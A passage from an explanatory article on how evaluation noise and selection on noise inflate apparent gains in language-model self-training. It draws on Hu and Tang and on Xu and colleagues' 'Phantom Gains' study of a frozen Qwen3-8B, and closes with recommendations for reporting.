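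| Estimate | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Own score, shrunk by estimated reliability | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 unused questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-question audit scores only the starting and current instructions, which takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score candidates. It removes the bias, but a single estimate still has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 6 points, nearly as much as the average gain. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The same limit applies to audits of filtered data. A small sample may be enough to reveal a large error share but not to distinguish a small gain from no gain.

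### Gains by a model that never trained

Noise in data selection leads a developer to train on worse responses, while noise in evaluation doesn't change the model but makes its measured improvement inaccurate. A perfect verifier removes only the selection noise.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured evaluation noise by running a frozen model, Qwen3-8B, through the same tests as their trained models. They had it answer 200 mathematics problems twice, with random sampling turned off. It appeared to lose 9 problems it had solved before and gain 6 new ones, although it had not changed. Most such differences came from how the server batches requests. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Judging each problem by its success rate over 128 samples left one apparent loss and no gains.

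Some researchers count a model as having learned something new when it solves a problem that the original model never solved in many attempts. By that standard, the frozen model would count as having learned something new, because it later solved 7 of the 25 competition problems that it had failed on all 128 previous attempts.

This is selection on noise again, because the 25 problems were chosen for having no successes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts. Requiring two successes removed all seven false discoveries. But when Xu and colleagues made 110 comparisons between evaluations of the frozen model, the stricter rule still produced false discoveries on 5.8% of the unsolved problems.

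To solve this, they pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether each trained model's success rate was significantly higher. They checked the method by treating each evaluation of the untrained model as if it came from a trained one, and found no improvements in any of the 11.

They used this baseline to compare self-training with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's responses. The models trained for three rounds on the same stream of problems, with similar amounts of data. The table covers 60 competition problems, including 22 that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Commas separate results from different training runs.

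| Training data | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses that match the majority answer | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own responses with the correct answer | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Correct responses from a stronger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (frozen model) | | 0 | 0 |

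Distillation clearly helped more on the rarely solved problems. On the ten problems the original model never solved, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment used one model and fairly light training, so longer self-training might do better.

The first two rows differ mainly in selection noise. In the first majority-vote run, 78% to 81% of the answers that the filter treated as correct were correct, compared with all of them in the second row. The cleaner filter made no clear difference to accuracy. But the majority-vote runs differed from each other by up to 4.8 points, so a single run with the cleaner filter couldn't have revealed a modest benefit. The untrained model's accuracy varied by less than 1 point between evaluations, so most of the variation between runs came from training.

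A model can also get worse at some problems without its average accuracy falling. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, training on correct responses raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems it had solved before. A frozen model evaluated the same number of times appeared to lose about 8.

Evaluation errors can also be systematic. On the larger set, distillation made the model's responses longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. The grader marked those responses wrong, so the most effective training method appeared to destroy the most abilities.

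### What a study should report

Both Hu and Tang and Xu and colleagues end with recommendations for reporting. Combined with the rescoring procedure, they suggest that a study of reward-filtered training should report:

- the selection rule, and the average score of the kept responses and of all responses to the same prompts
- the kept responses' advantage on a measure that played no part in selection, with its uncertainty and the method used to put both measures on one scale
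- how often the two scorers make the same mistakes, checked against a small set of trusted ratings
- the same comparison for the trained model's responses to new prompts, repeated after every round
- results for a control model trained on randomly chosen responses
- results for a frozen model that goes through the same evaluation several times (Xu and colleagues found four repeats too few for one of their statistics, which settled down only at nine)
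- results from at least three training runs on the same test problems, with response lengths and the share of responses cut off at the limit
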